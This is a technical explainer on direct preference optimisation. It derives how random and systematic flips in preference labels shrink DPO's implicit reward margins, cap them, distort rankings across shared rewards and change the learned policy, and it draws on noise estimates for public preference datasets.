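# How flipped preference labels distort DPO's implicit reward and learned policy

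## Direct preference optimisation and what counts as a flipped label

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response an annotator (a person or another language model) preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model on the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses that score well. DPO skips both steps and fits the language model to the labels directly.

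If an annotator clicks the wrong button, or picks the longer answer because it looks more thorough, the dataset may list the worse response as the better one. DPO has no separate reward model that developers could inspect or repair, so a reversed label directly affects the language model. The amount of harm depends on how the label came to be reversed, and many labels that look wrong are not.

### From preferences to a loss

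DPO starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a true reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Write $D$ for the true reward gap, $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$, and $p$ for the clean preference probability, meaning the chance that the annotator prefers $y_1$. Then

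$$p=\sigma(D)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-D}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives $p=0.5$, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Going the other way, $D=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is the log-odds of $p$.

The language model is a policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to every possible response. Training begins from a frozen copy, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stands after supervised fine-tuning on good examples. RLHF looks for the policy that earns a high reward without straying far from this reference:

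$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty matters because a learned reward is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

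This problem has an exact solution. For one prompt, divide the objective by $-\beta$, and the task becomes minimising the average of

$$\log\pi(y|x)-\log\left[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution. It only needs dividing by its sum over all responses, $Z(x)$. After that division, the quantity to minimise is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the normalised distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

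$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In practice $Z(x)$ is out of reach, since it is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by running the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\left[\log\pi^*(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)+\log Z(x)\right]$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the gap between them. What remains expresses $D$ entirely through probabilities that a language model can compute. DPO then puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$. The implicit reward of a response is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the implicit reward margin $u$ is the difference in implicit reward between the two responses:

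$$u=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}$$

If the dataset records $y_1$ as preferred, the loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$. If it records $y_2$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(-u)$.

Only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt matter, because adding an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an implicit reward can represent any reward consistent with the Bradley-Terry model up to such a shift, so the change of variables loses no generality.

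### Where the margin settles

The loss is that of a logistic regression, which makes it easy to work out where training is heading. Let $q$ be the recorded preference probability, the chance that the dataset lists $y_1$ as preferred, whatever happened to the label on the way. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, write the expected loss on a single pair as

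$$-q\log\sigma(u)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-u)$$

Its slope in $u$ is $\sigma(u)-q$. The loss is therefore lowest where $\sigma(u)=q$, which gives

$$u=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The margin settles at the log-odds of the recorded preference probability. With faithful labels $q=p$, the log-odds of $p$ is $D$, and DPO recovers the true reward gap exactly. With unfaithful labels it recovers some other number just as exactly, and nothing in the loss gives the difference away. So the effect of any mislabelling on the margin comes down to its effect on $q$. (Beta does not appear in the result. It governs how far the policy has to move to produce a given margin.)

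The rule assumes unlimited labels and a free choice of $u$ for every pair, but real training has neither. A typical dataset holds one label per pair, which makes the observed frequency 100% and its log-odds infinite. The margin of an isolated pair would therefore keep growing for as long as training lasted. Sharing the network's parameters across all pairs limits this growth, because labels on similar pairs act roughly like repeated labels on the same pair, and opposing labels offset each other.

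That sharing also introduces errors. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained Gemma and Mistral models of 2 to 7 billion parameters both with DPO and as explicit reward models. Both kinds of reward ranked responses about equally well on test pairs from the training distribution. Across five out-of-distribution settings, the implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one, by 3% on average and 7% at worst. A margin can therefore differ from the log-odds of $q$ for reasons unrelated to flipped labels, so the rule is best read as giving the value that the margin tends toward in training.

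### Three things called noise

Papers on preference learning use "noise" for ordinary disagreement between annotators, for random flips and for systematic flips. These three affect $q$ differently, and ordinary disagreement doesn't change it in any way that needs correcting.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of annotators splitting over verbosity. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. If 70% of annotators would choose the long answer (an invented figure), then $p=0.7$ and $D=0.85$. Out of 1,000 honest labels, about 300 would favour the short answer. These 300 are not mistakes, since a reward gap of 0.85 produces this split, and DPO fitted to all 1,000 labels correctly puts the margin at 0.85.

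The model can learn how strongly people prefer the majority's response only from the share of labels that disagree. Suppose an engineer mistakes the 300 minority labels for errors and changes them to match the majority. The recorded probability becomes 1 and its log-odds become infinite, so the model learns that nobody could want the short answer. Deleting just half of the 300 also distorts the margin, because 700 labels against 150 give 1.54, nearly twice the true gap.

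A similar effect appears in trained reward models. Zhang and colleagues fitted two explicit Bradley-Terry models to MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. One was trained on each pair's majority vote and the other on every individual label. On pairs that most annotators had called ties, the majority-vote model gave the response it scored higher an average preference probability of 0.66, compared with 0.58 for the model trained on all labels. But neither model could reliably distinguish pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on.

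A flip, by contrast, happens after the annotator has formed a preference. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) define random flips as reversals that affect each true preference with the same probability, the flip rate $e$, which is below one half. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) lists sloppiness, misread instructions and faults in the labelling interface as causes. On the necklace pair, a flip rate of 30% would reverse majority and minority labels at the same rate, lowering $q$ from 0.70 to 0.58. The pair with 30% minority labels and no flips therefore has a different margin from the same pair with 30% of its labels flipped.

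We cannot distinguish genuine disagreement from flipped labels using the labels alone. A recorded split of 70 to 30 fits $p=0.7$ with no flips as well as it fits $p=0.9$ with a flip rate of 25%. The true reward gap is 0.85 in the first case and 2.2 in the second. Collecting more labels of the same quality makes the estimate of $q$ more precise but does not resolve the ambiguity.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, distinguish two kinds of noise. Their "mislabeled" data contain random flips. In their "uncertain" data, each label is drawn at random and favours the first response with probability $\sigma(D/\omega)$. At $\omega=1$ this is the Bradley-Terry model, and a larger $\omega$ has the same effect as a smaller reward gap. Their clean dataset has a fixed right answer for every pair, so their results on flips start from data with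 no disagreement.

Systematic flips are reversals whose probability depends on the responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two common sources: longer answers look more helpful, and annotators prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. Qu and colleagues allow for such flips by giving each direction of reversal its own rate and letting both rates vary from pair to pair, so $q$ can shift toward one side.

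Disagreement is not always easy to distinguish from a systematic flip. If annotators like long answers, and the developer wants whatever annotators like, length is part of the true reward and belongs in $D$. If the developer wants the answer that annotators would choose after checking the facts, the same labels contain systematic flips. I don't think anyone can settle this from the data; someone has to say what the true reward is meant to be.

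When two responses are about equally good, $p$ is near one half, $D$ is near zero, and either label is defensible, so there is hardly any preference to flip. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) therefore sorts recorded labels into clean, flipped and tied, and discourages large margins on pairs that look like ties.

### Noise estimates for real datasets

Most public preference datasets do not let researchers measure $p$ directly. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* points out that the major ones either used a single annotator or merged several votes into one label. Researchers have measured related quantities instead.

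Zhang and colleagues used the individual votes behind MultiPref (10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each) to count the pairs on which annotators picked different winners, excluding pairs where no annotator had more than a slight preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) checked whether the same annotator gave conflicting scores on similar prompts. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Song, Watson and colleagues audited HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They showed the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro randomly chosen pairs, each beside the similar pair that contradicted it most, and asked which label, if any, was flipped.

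Two other papers used reward models to check labels. *RLTHF* (2025) trained one on all the human labels in a dataset, then counted the labels it contradicted. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) scored several open DPO datasets with a reward model trained elsewhere.

| Dataset | Figure | What it measures | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | 39% of pairs | Disagreement between annotators | Zhang and colleagues |
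| HelpSteer2 | 24% of pairs | Disagreement between annotators | Zhang and colleagues |
| PRISM | Over half of similar-prompt pairs, for the median annotator | One annotator's inconsistency | *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* |
| PluriHarms | About a third, for the median annotator | One annotator's inconsistency | *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* |
| HH-RLHF, training split | 14.9% of random pairs | Error, as a language model judges it | Song and colleagues |
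| HH-RLHF, test split | 18.4% of random pairs | Error, as a language model judges it | Song and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | 25% of labels | Conflict with a reward model trained on the same labels | *RLTHF* |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 20% of labels | Conflict with a reward model trained on the same labels | *RLTHF* |
| TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer | 20–30% of pairs | Conflict with a separate reward model | Djuhera and colleagues |

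The reward-model figures provide little evidence about flips. Even a reward model that had learned every true gap perfectly would contradict 30% of the honest labels on the necklace pair, because it always sides with the majority. Similarly, HH-RLHF could have a conflict rate of 25% without a single flip if its majorities averaged 75%. *RLTHF* found that reversing the contradicted labels before DPO helped on downstream tasks, and infers that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. That is some evidence of real errors, but reversing minority labels also pushes $q$ toward 1 and enlarges the margins, which might raise a win rate even if there were no errors to correct.

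Data cleaning research has the same difficulty. One method in *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) marks a fixed share of the pairs as incorrect, choosing those with the smallest reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The researchers tried shares of 10, 20, 30 and 40% and reported whichever worked best, so this "error rate" is a tuning parameter.

Song and colleagues come closest to measuring error, but their figures depend on which model judges the labels. When they had two language models besides Gemini judge the test pairs, any two of the three agreed on only 60–68% of pairs. Gemini alone had confirmed 191 errors in the test split, while all three models together confirmed 38. They attribute most of the difference to how strict each model is before it calls a label wrong. A language model also cannot distinguish a flipped label from an honest minority vote, so the 15% probably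 includes both. Im and Li cite earlier work that puts noise in HH-RLHF above 25%, but it would be a mistake to use that figure as $e$.

The disagreement figures can overstate label error, because annotators can disagree without any of them making a mistake. Four annotators voting independently on a pair with $p=0.7$ agree unanimously only about a quarter of the time ($0.7^4+0.3^4\approx0.25$). Zhang and colleagues found that over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* infers that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than 25%. Taken at face value, this means error explains the disagreement in under 10% of all MultiPref pairs and at most about 6% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. These estimates miss systematic flips, in which all the annotators wrongly prefer the same long or fluent answer and so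 agree with each other.

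## Random flips shrink the reward margin

With random flips at rate $e$, the dataset can list $y_1$ as preferred in two ways. Either the annotator preferred $y_1$ and the label survived, which has probability $(1-e)p$, or the annotator preferred $y_2$ and a flip reversed the label, which has probability $e(1-p)$. Adding the two gives the recorded preference probability:

$$q=(1-e)p+e(1-p)=e+(1-2e)p$$

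Chowdhury and colleagues start their analysis of noisy preferences from the same mixture. The reward margin converges to the log-odds of $q$. For the necklace pair with 30% flips, the margin is $\log(0.58/0.42)=0.32$, so DPO would learn only about 38% of the true gap of 0.85.

### An exact rule for the shrinkage

The effect on the margin is easier to see through the lead of $y_1$, meaning its share of the labels minus the share of $y_2$. Honest labels give a lead of $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. Reversing a label turns a vote for $y_1$ into a vote against it, so a fraction $1-e$ of the labels contributes the original lead and a fraction $e$ contributes its negative. The recorded lead is therefore

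$$2q-1=(1-2e)(2p-1)$$

A flip rate of 20% cuts a lead of 40 percentage points to 24, and a lead of 90 points to 54. The factor is the same for every pair. To get from leads back to rewards, we need one property of the logistic function: $2\sigma(t)-1=\tanh(t/2)$, where tanh (the hyperbolic tangent) is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. Since $p=\sigma(D)$ and DPO settles where $\sigma(u)=q$,

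$$\tanh\frac{u}{2}=(1-2e)\tanh\frac{D}{2}$$

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, write the Bradley-Terry model with tanh to isolate the part that a reversed label negates. They give each comparison a reliability weight $w$, the probability that its label matches the true preference, and show that this weight multiplies the tanh term in the likelihood by $2w-1$. Setting $w=1-e$ for every comparison gives the identity above.

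If $e$ is below one half, $1-2e$ is positive, so $u$ has the same sign as $D$. With unlimited labels, and if each margin can be fitted independently, random flips therefore never make DPO score the worse response of a pair above the better one. A larger true gap still produces a larger margin. At $e=0.5$ the labels are purely random and every margin is zero. Above $0.5$, DPO learns the reverse of the true preferences.

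When the true gap $D$ is small, $u\approx(1-2e)D$, because $\tanh(t/2)$ is almost equal to $t/2$ near zero. At $e=0.2$, a true gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.296, close to the 0.300 that this approximation gives.

Large gaps run into a ceiling. However much better $y_1$ is, $\tanh(D/2)$ cannot exceed 1. The recorded probability therefore cannot exceed $1-e$, and the margin cannot exceed

$$\log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

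At a flip rate of 20% this is $\log 4$, or 1.39. (During training, the same value is the point at which the gradients from correct and flipped labels cancel on a pair with an obvious winner.)

The margins below are calculations from the identity. They assume unlimited labels and are not measurements on trained models.

| True gap $D$ | $e=0.1$ | $e=0.2$ | $e=0.3$ | $e=0.4$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
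| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Ceiling | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

### Clear-cut preferences lose most

Random flips scale the reward gap by approximately $1-2e$ only when the gap is small. At a flip rate of 20%, this factor is 0.6. A gap of 0.5 shrinks to 59% of its size and a gap of 1 to 57%, both close to the approximation, but a gap of 2 shrinks to 49% and a gap of 4 to 33%. Multiplying the gap of 4 by 0.6 would give 2.4, almost twice the correct value of 1.32.

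Random flips shrink large margins the most because honest labels on a clear-cut pair rarely favour the worse response, and the size of the margin depends on how rare those labels are. With a true gap of 4, about 18 honest labels in 1,000 favour the worse response. Flipping 20% of the labels raises that number to about 211, nearly twelve times as many. With a gap of 0.5, about 378 honest labels in 1,000 already favour the worse response, and the same flip rate raises the number to about 427. DPO fits flipped labels the same way as honest ones, so it learns a much smaller margin for the clear-cut pair than the true gap.

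This also means that low flip rates can greatly weaken strong preferences. Flipping 10% of the labels roughly halves a gap of 4, to 2.05. Even a 1% rate caps the gap at 4.6 and reduces a gap of 6 to about 4.4. Large gaps become nearly equal at a 20% rate, where gaps of 4 and 8 shrink to 1.32 and 1.39, though DPO still learns that the second is larger. The effect on generated text also depends on beta, which converts margins into changes in probability.

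Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove the corresponding result for probabilities. At the DPO optimum, random flips at rate $e$ move the predicted preference probability by $2e\,|p-\tfrac12|$, which is largest when $p$ is near 0 or 1. By this formula, a 20% flip rate lowers the prediction from 0.62 to 0.57 for the pair with a gap of 0.5, and from 0.98 to 0.79 for the pair with a gap of 4. The contrast between the pairs is even larger on the reward scale, because a small change in probability near 1 corresponds to a large change in log-odds.

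Random flips therefore differ from Im and Li's "uncertain" labels, under which the margin settles at exactly $D/\omega$ and has no upper bound. An $\omega$ chosen to match the effect of a 20% flip rate on close pairs would leave the margin far too large on clear-cut pairs.

### The same shift elsewhere

Most work on noisy DPO describes the shift in general terms without calculating its size. Qu and colleagues observe that the optimal margin differs from its clean value whenever $q\neq p$. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the log-odds with and without noise differ, call this a bias in preferences, and design their corrected loss to remove it.

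Random flips shrink large reward margins more than small ones, so large margins need a stronger correction under the weighting scheme that Qu and colleagues propose. The scheme gives labels favouring one response more weight than labels favouring the other, which adds the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights to the margin. At a flip rate of 20%, restoring a margin of 0.5 takes a ratio of about 1.2 to 1, while restoring a margin of 4 takes about 15 to 1.

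Engineers sometimes introduce the same shrinkage on purpose through label smoothing, which replaces a label of "certainly $y_1$" with a softer one, such as "90% $y_1$ and 10% $y_2$", to limit overfitting. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) analyses a smoothed preference loss and finds that the optimal prediction is $p+\alpha-2p\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the amount of smoothing. This is the formula for $q$ with $\alpha$ in place of $e$. Smoothing clean labels by 10% therefore has the same optimum as flipping 10% of them at random, so the $e=0.1$ column of the table applies to both. Unlike random flipping, smoothing adds no random variation to the labels, which matters when data are limited.

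Statisticians studied this problem long before DPO, in logistic regressions on survey answers and diagnostic tests that are sometimes wrong. Chatterjee, Bandyopadhyay and Adhya (2016), in *Pseudo-likelihood and bootstrapped pseudo-likelihood inference in logistic regression model with misclassified responses*, use a version of the formula for $q$ with separate error rates for the two kinds of mistake. They warn that ignoring the mistakes can bias the estimated coefficients severely towards zero. *Robust Neural Network Classification via Double Regularization* (2021) proves that, in a regression with a single explanatory variable, wrong labels make the standard method underestimate the coefficient if the chance of an error depends only on the true label. A coefficient in these models plays the same role as the reward's scale in DPO, so both results agree with the shrinkage derived here.

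### When several pairs share one reward

The identity determines each margin independently. But each response has a single reward, so the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. The shrunken reward gaps do not satisfy this constraint, although the true ones do.

Suppose three answers to one prompt have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and 20% of labels are flipped at random. For each neighbouring pair, the true gap is 2 and the margin that fits the labels is 0.99, which would put the best answer 1.97 above the worst. But for the best and worst answers compared directly, the true gap is 4 and the margin that fits the labels is 1.32. No set of rewards can produce all three margins, because labels with random flips no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model that DPO assumes.

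If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the compromise that minimises the total loss puts neighbouring answers 0.79 apart and the extremes 1.58 apart. The easy comparison, between the extremes, lowers the margins on the two harder ones. Its own margin ends up above the ceiling of 1.39, so the ceiling is strict only for a margin that nothing else constrains.

Shared rewards can even reverse an ordering. Consider four answers A, B, C and D with true rewards 4, 3, 1 and 0. The dataset compares A with D, B with C, and C with D, and again 20% of the labels are flipped at random. These three comparisons do not conflict, so each margin settles at its value in the table:

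| Comparison | True gap | Learned margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over D | 4 | 1.32 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.99 |
| C over D | 1 | 0.57 |
| B over D, by addition | 3 | 1.56 |

The implicit reward now ranks B above A, although A is better by one point and clean labels would have recovered that margin exactly. DPO has learned the right sign for every pair in the dataset but the wrong one for A and B, which nobody compared. This happens because of the ceiling. A's advantage comes from one large gap, which the flips compress heavily, while B's comes from two smaller gaps that keep more of their size.

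This is a constructed case, and it needs several comparisons on the same prompt. A typical DPO dataset has one pair per prompt, so comparisons interact only through the network's parameters, and how often such reversals occur there has to be measured. Still, a trained model has to rank many responses that no annotator compared, and it may rank them incorrectly even if the reward margins keep the correct sign on the labelled pairs.

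Luo and colleagues describe conditions under which this problem does not arise. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, that flips are independent of those features, and that the distribution of feature differences between responses is rotationally symmetric, meaning that it is the same in every direction of feature space. With unlimited data, flips then change only the overall size of the weights that DPO learns, not their direction. Every margin shrinks by the same factor and keeps its sign, including margins for pairs outside the dataset. Symmetry is a strong assumption for real text, where features such as length and formality tend to occur together.

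Their simulations are consistent with this shrinkage. Averaged over random flip rates from 10 to 40%, DPO's estimate of the weights had a relative error of 0.632 and an angle error, which measures direction alone, of 0.383. A loss corrected for the flip rate reduced the relative error to 0.406 and left the angle error at 0.383. Much of the error it removed was therefore in scale. But fitting the unflipped labels gave an angle error of 0.150, so random flips also made the direction less accurate on finite samples.

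### Telling flips from weak preferences

We cannot distinguish flips from honest disagreement using the labels on one pair. Even a large set of close pairs helps little, because random flips affect their labels almost exactly as a smaller reward scale would. Chatterjee and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that the logistic curve is close to a straight line between probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, so the error rate and the coefficients are difficult to separate unless the sample contains enough cases outside that range. The range covers all reward gaps smaller than about 2.2.

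Pairs with an obvious winner can reveal the flip rate, because flips limit how often the better answer can be recorded as preferred. Suppose annotators compare a helpful answer with a string of random characters 1,000 times, and the dataset records 200 votes for the random characters. Almost no annotator would have meant to vote that way, so the flip rate must be near 20%. If flips are equally common on all pairs, this estimate can be used to correct the vote shares on close pairs.

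The correction fails if close pairs have a different flip rate from other pairs. Luo and colleagues calculate how accurately anyone could tell whether a single label was flipped, even if they knew the true reward and a flip was as likely as not. By their formula, the best possible guess would be wrong 38% of the time for a reward gap of 0.5 and 1.8% of the time for a gap of 4. They also point out that only close pairs carry information about the reward's scale, because labels on clear-cut pairs are almost always correct at any scale. Flips among close pairs look like ordinary disagreement and, if they are common enough, bias every estimate of the scale, including the one from their own method.

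### Existing errors and injected flips

To study label noise, researchers often take a public dataset and flip a chosen share of its labels. The dataset usually contains errors already, so the labels have passed through two sources of flips. Each source multiplies the lead by its own factor. If the two are independent, with rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, the combined factor is

$$1-2e=(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$$

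Suppose 25% of the labels are already randomly flipped, and researchers then flip 20% at random. The combined factor is $0.5\times0.6=0.3$, the same as for a single flip rate of 35%. Adding the rates would give 45%, but 5% of the labels are flipped twice and end up correct. These labels are included twice in the sum, so the actual flip rate is $45\%-2\times5\%=35\%$.

Experiments that inject random flips into an already noisy dataset understate how much the same flips would shrink the margin for clear-cut preferences in a clean one. With clean labels, flipping 20% reduces a true gap of 4 to a margin of 1.32, a loss of 67%. If 25% of the labels are already wrong, the margin starts at 1.05 and the same flips reduce it to 0.60, a loss of 43%. For small gaps, the injected flips remove about 40% of the margin in either case.

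Qu and colleagues, for instance, injected flips at 20, 30 and 40% into HH-RLHF. An audit by Song and colleagues found errors in about 15% of the dataset's training labels. If all of these errors were random flips independent of the injected ones, which probably overstates the errors, the total flip rates would be 29, 36 and 43%. At the highest setting, the factor on small gaps would then be 0.14 instead of the 0.20 implied by the nominal 40% rate.

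Injecting random flips at rate $e_2$ multiplies the dataset's existing lead by $1-2e_2$, whether the earlier errors were random or systematic. If systematic errors gave the lead to the wrong response, the random flips bring the margin closer to zero but don't correct its sign.

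## How the shrunken margins change the policy

A reward margin affects users only through the text that the policy produces. Rearranging the definition of the implicit reward margin $u$ gives the policy's odds between two responses:

$$\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi(y_2|x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}\;e^{u/\beta}$$

With faithful labels, DPO multiplies the reference model's odds by $e^{D/\beta}$. Random flips replace $D$ with the smaller $u$, so the multiplier becomes $e^{u/\beta}$. Since $u$ is the log-odds of $q$, this equals $\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, a typical setting, the multiplier is the recorded odds to the tenth power, so small changes in the labels can have large effects on the generated text.

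### Flips act like a larger beta

For small gaps $u\approx(1-2e)D$, so the exponent is about $(1-2e)D/\beta$. Faithful labels would give the same exponent if beta were

$$\frac{\beta}{1-2e}$$

A flip rate of 20% therefore makes a beta of 0.1 behave like 0.167, and a rate of 40% makes it behave like 0.5. As $e$ approaches one half, the equivalent beta goes to infinity, and Chowdhury and colleagues note that the optimal policy in that limit is the reference policy.

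Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model produces each half the time, $\beta=0.1$, and the better response leads by $D=0.2$. Annotators would prefer it only 55% of the time. The exponent is 2, though, so DPO trained on faithful labels produces it 88% of the time. With 20% of labels flipped the margin falls to 0.12, the exponent to 1.2, and the share to 77%. Lowering beta to 0.06 brings the exponent back to 2 and the share back to 88%. (These figures, like the others in this section unless a source is named, are calculations that assume unlimited labels.)

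The flips make this policy move less far from the reference, but in the same direction. It is exactly the policy that RLHF would choose for the true reward at a beta of 0.167. Compared with the policy learned from faithful labels, its gain in average reward over the reference is 30% smaller, and its KL divergence from the reference is 54% smaller. Its gain on the objective that DPO is meant to maximise, reward minus beta times the divergence, is only 11% smaller.

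Experiments that raise the flip rate while holding $\beta$ fixed therefore mix two effects: the policy moves less, and it moves in the wrong direction. Lowering $\beta$ can correct only the first, and it also amplifies the effect of every other error in the margins. If limited data causes an error of 0.05 in a margin, the policy's odds are wrong by a factor of 1.6 at $\beta=0.1$ and 2.3 at $\beta=0.06$.

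### No single beta undoes the flips

Larger gaps shrink by more than $1-2e$, so each size of gap would need its own correction. For a flip rate of 20% and $\beta=0.1$:

| True gap $D$ | Learned margin $u$ | Beta with the same effect on clean labels | Beta that would undo the flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.167 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.176 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.203 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.303 | 0.033 |
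| 8 | 1.39 | 0.578 | 0.017 |

A beta of 0.033 would restore the effect of a gap of 4, but it would also raise the better response's probability in the two-response example to 97%, well above the 88% that its small lead justifies.

The reference model determines whether the lost margin on a clear-cut pair matters. If the reference gives both responses equal probability, a gap of 4 produces an exponent of 40 with faithful labels and 13.2 with 20% flips. In both cases, the policy chooses the better response more than 99.999% of the time.

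But the reference model rarely gives two long responses equal probability. A language model computes a response's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so if each token of a 200-token response is about 10% less probable than the corresponding token of another response, the whole response is less probable by a factor of about $e^{20}$, or 500 million. If the better response is the less probable one, DPO needs an exponent above 20 to make the policy favor it. Faithful labels give an exponent of 40, which is more than enough. With 20% flips the exponent is 13.2, which falls short by 6.8, so the policy produces the better response only about once for every 900 times it produces the other.

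The implicit reward still ranks this pair correctly because it measures change from the reference model, and DPO did raise the better response's odds, though not by enough. The pair would count as a success under preference accuracy, which depends only on the implicit reward's ordering.

When nothing else constrains the margin between two responses, the ceiling on that margin also limits how far the policy can move their odds from the reference model's. The policy can multiply those odds by at most $\left(\frac{1-e}{e}\right)^{1/\beta}$. At a flip rate of 20% and $\beta=0.1$, this limit is $4^{10}$, about a million, however much better one response is. At $\beta=0.01$, which Luo and colleagues used to fine-tune a language model on flipped labels, the limit is $4^{100}$, so it would far less often stop the policy from overcoming the reference model's preferences.

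### The learned reward depends on which pairs are compared

If three responses have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, no single reward function can reproduce their shrunken margins. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that preference probabilities fit a Bradley-Terry model if and only if each response can be assigned a positive number so that, for every compared pair, the odds of preferring one response to the other equal the ratio of their numbers. Random flips shrink large margins by a greater proportion than small ones, so they break this condition for any three responses with three different rewards, provided the dataset compares all three pairs.

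Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of KL divergences, one for each pair, between the recorded preference probability and the probability implied by the learned reward. Each pair's weight is how often the dataset compares it. The weights make no difference with clean labels, because the true reward brings every divergence to zero. When labels are flipped, no reward fits every pair, so some divergence always remains and the weights determine how it is distributed across the pairs.

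When all pairs are compared equally often, the margin between neighbouring answers is 0.79. It rises to 0.99 if the dataset almost never compares the extremes and falls to 0.66 if it compares almost only the extremes, assuming in both cases that the two neighbouring pairs are equally common. The same rewards and flip rate can therefore have the same effect as making beta 2.0 to 3.0 times as large. At $\beta=1$, with equal reference probabilities, a policy trained on faithful labels would produce the best answer 87% of the time. With the flips, it does so 56% to 66% of the time, depending on the mix of comparisons.

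Some developers build preference pairs without annotators by taking the preferred response from a good generator and the rejected one from a bad generator. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the two responses are drawn independently, the resulting preferences always fit a Bradley-Terry model, in which a response's reward is the log of its probability under the good generator divided by its probability under the bad one. Random flips make the two positions dependent, because a poor response in the preferred position suggests that the pair was swapped, which makes a good response in the rejected position more likely. In general, no reward then reproduces the recorded preferences.

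### Reversed orderings and complete comparisons

The compromise can put responses in the wrong order. In the four-answer example with true rewards A = 4, B = 3, C = 1 and D = 0, DPO scored B above A by 0.24 when trained only on comparisons of A with D, B with C, and C with D. At $\beta=0.1$ with equal reference probabilities, the policy then produces B 91% of the time and A 9%. With clean labels, it would produce A more than 99.99% of the time. The policy trained on noisy labels still has a much higher average reward than the reference, 3.1 compared with 2.

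Lowering $\beta$ to offset the flips makes this error worse, because a smaller $\beta$ concentrates the policy on the response with the highest learned reward, which here is B, the wrong one. At $\beta=0.06$, the policy produces B 98% of the time.

Such a reversal can happen however large A's true lead is. If the dataset compares A only with D, A's learned reward can exceed D's by at most the ceiling of 1.39, whether the true gap is 4 or 40. Another response can exceed that limit through a series of smaller gaps. If B's true reward is 1.3 above C's and C's is 1.3 above D's, the flips shrink each gap to about 0.715, so B's learned reward ends up about 1.43 above D's, and therefore above A's.

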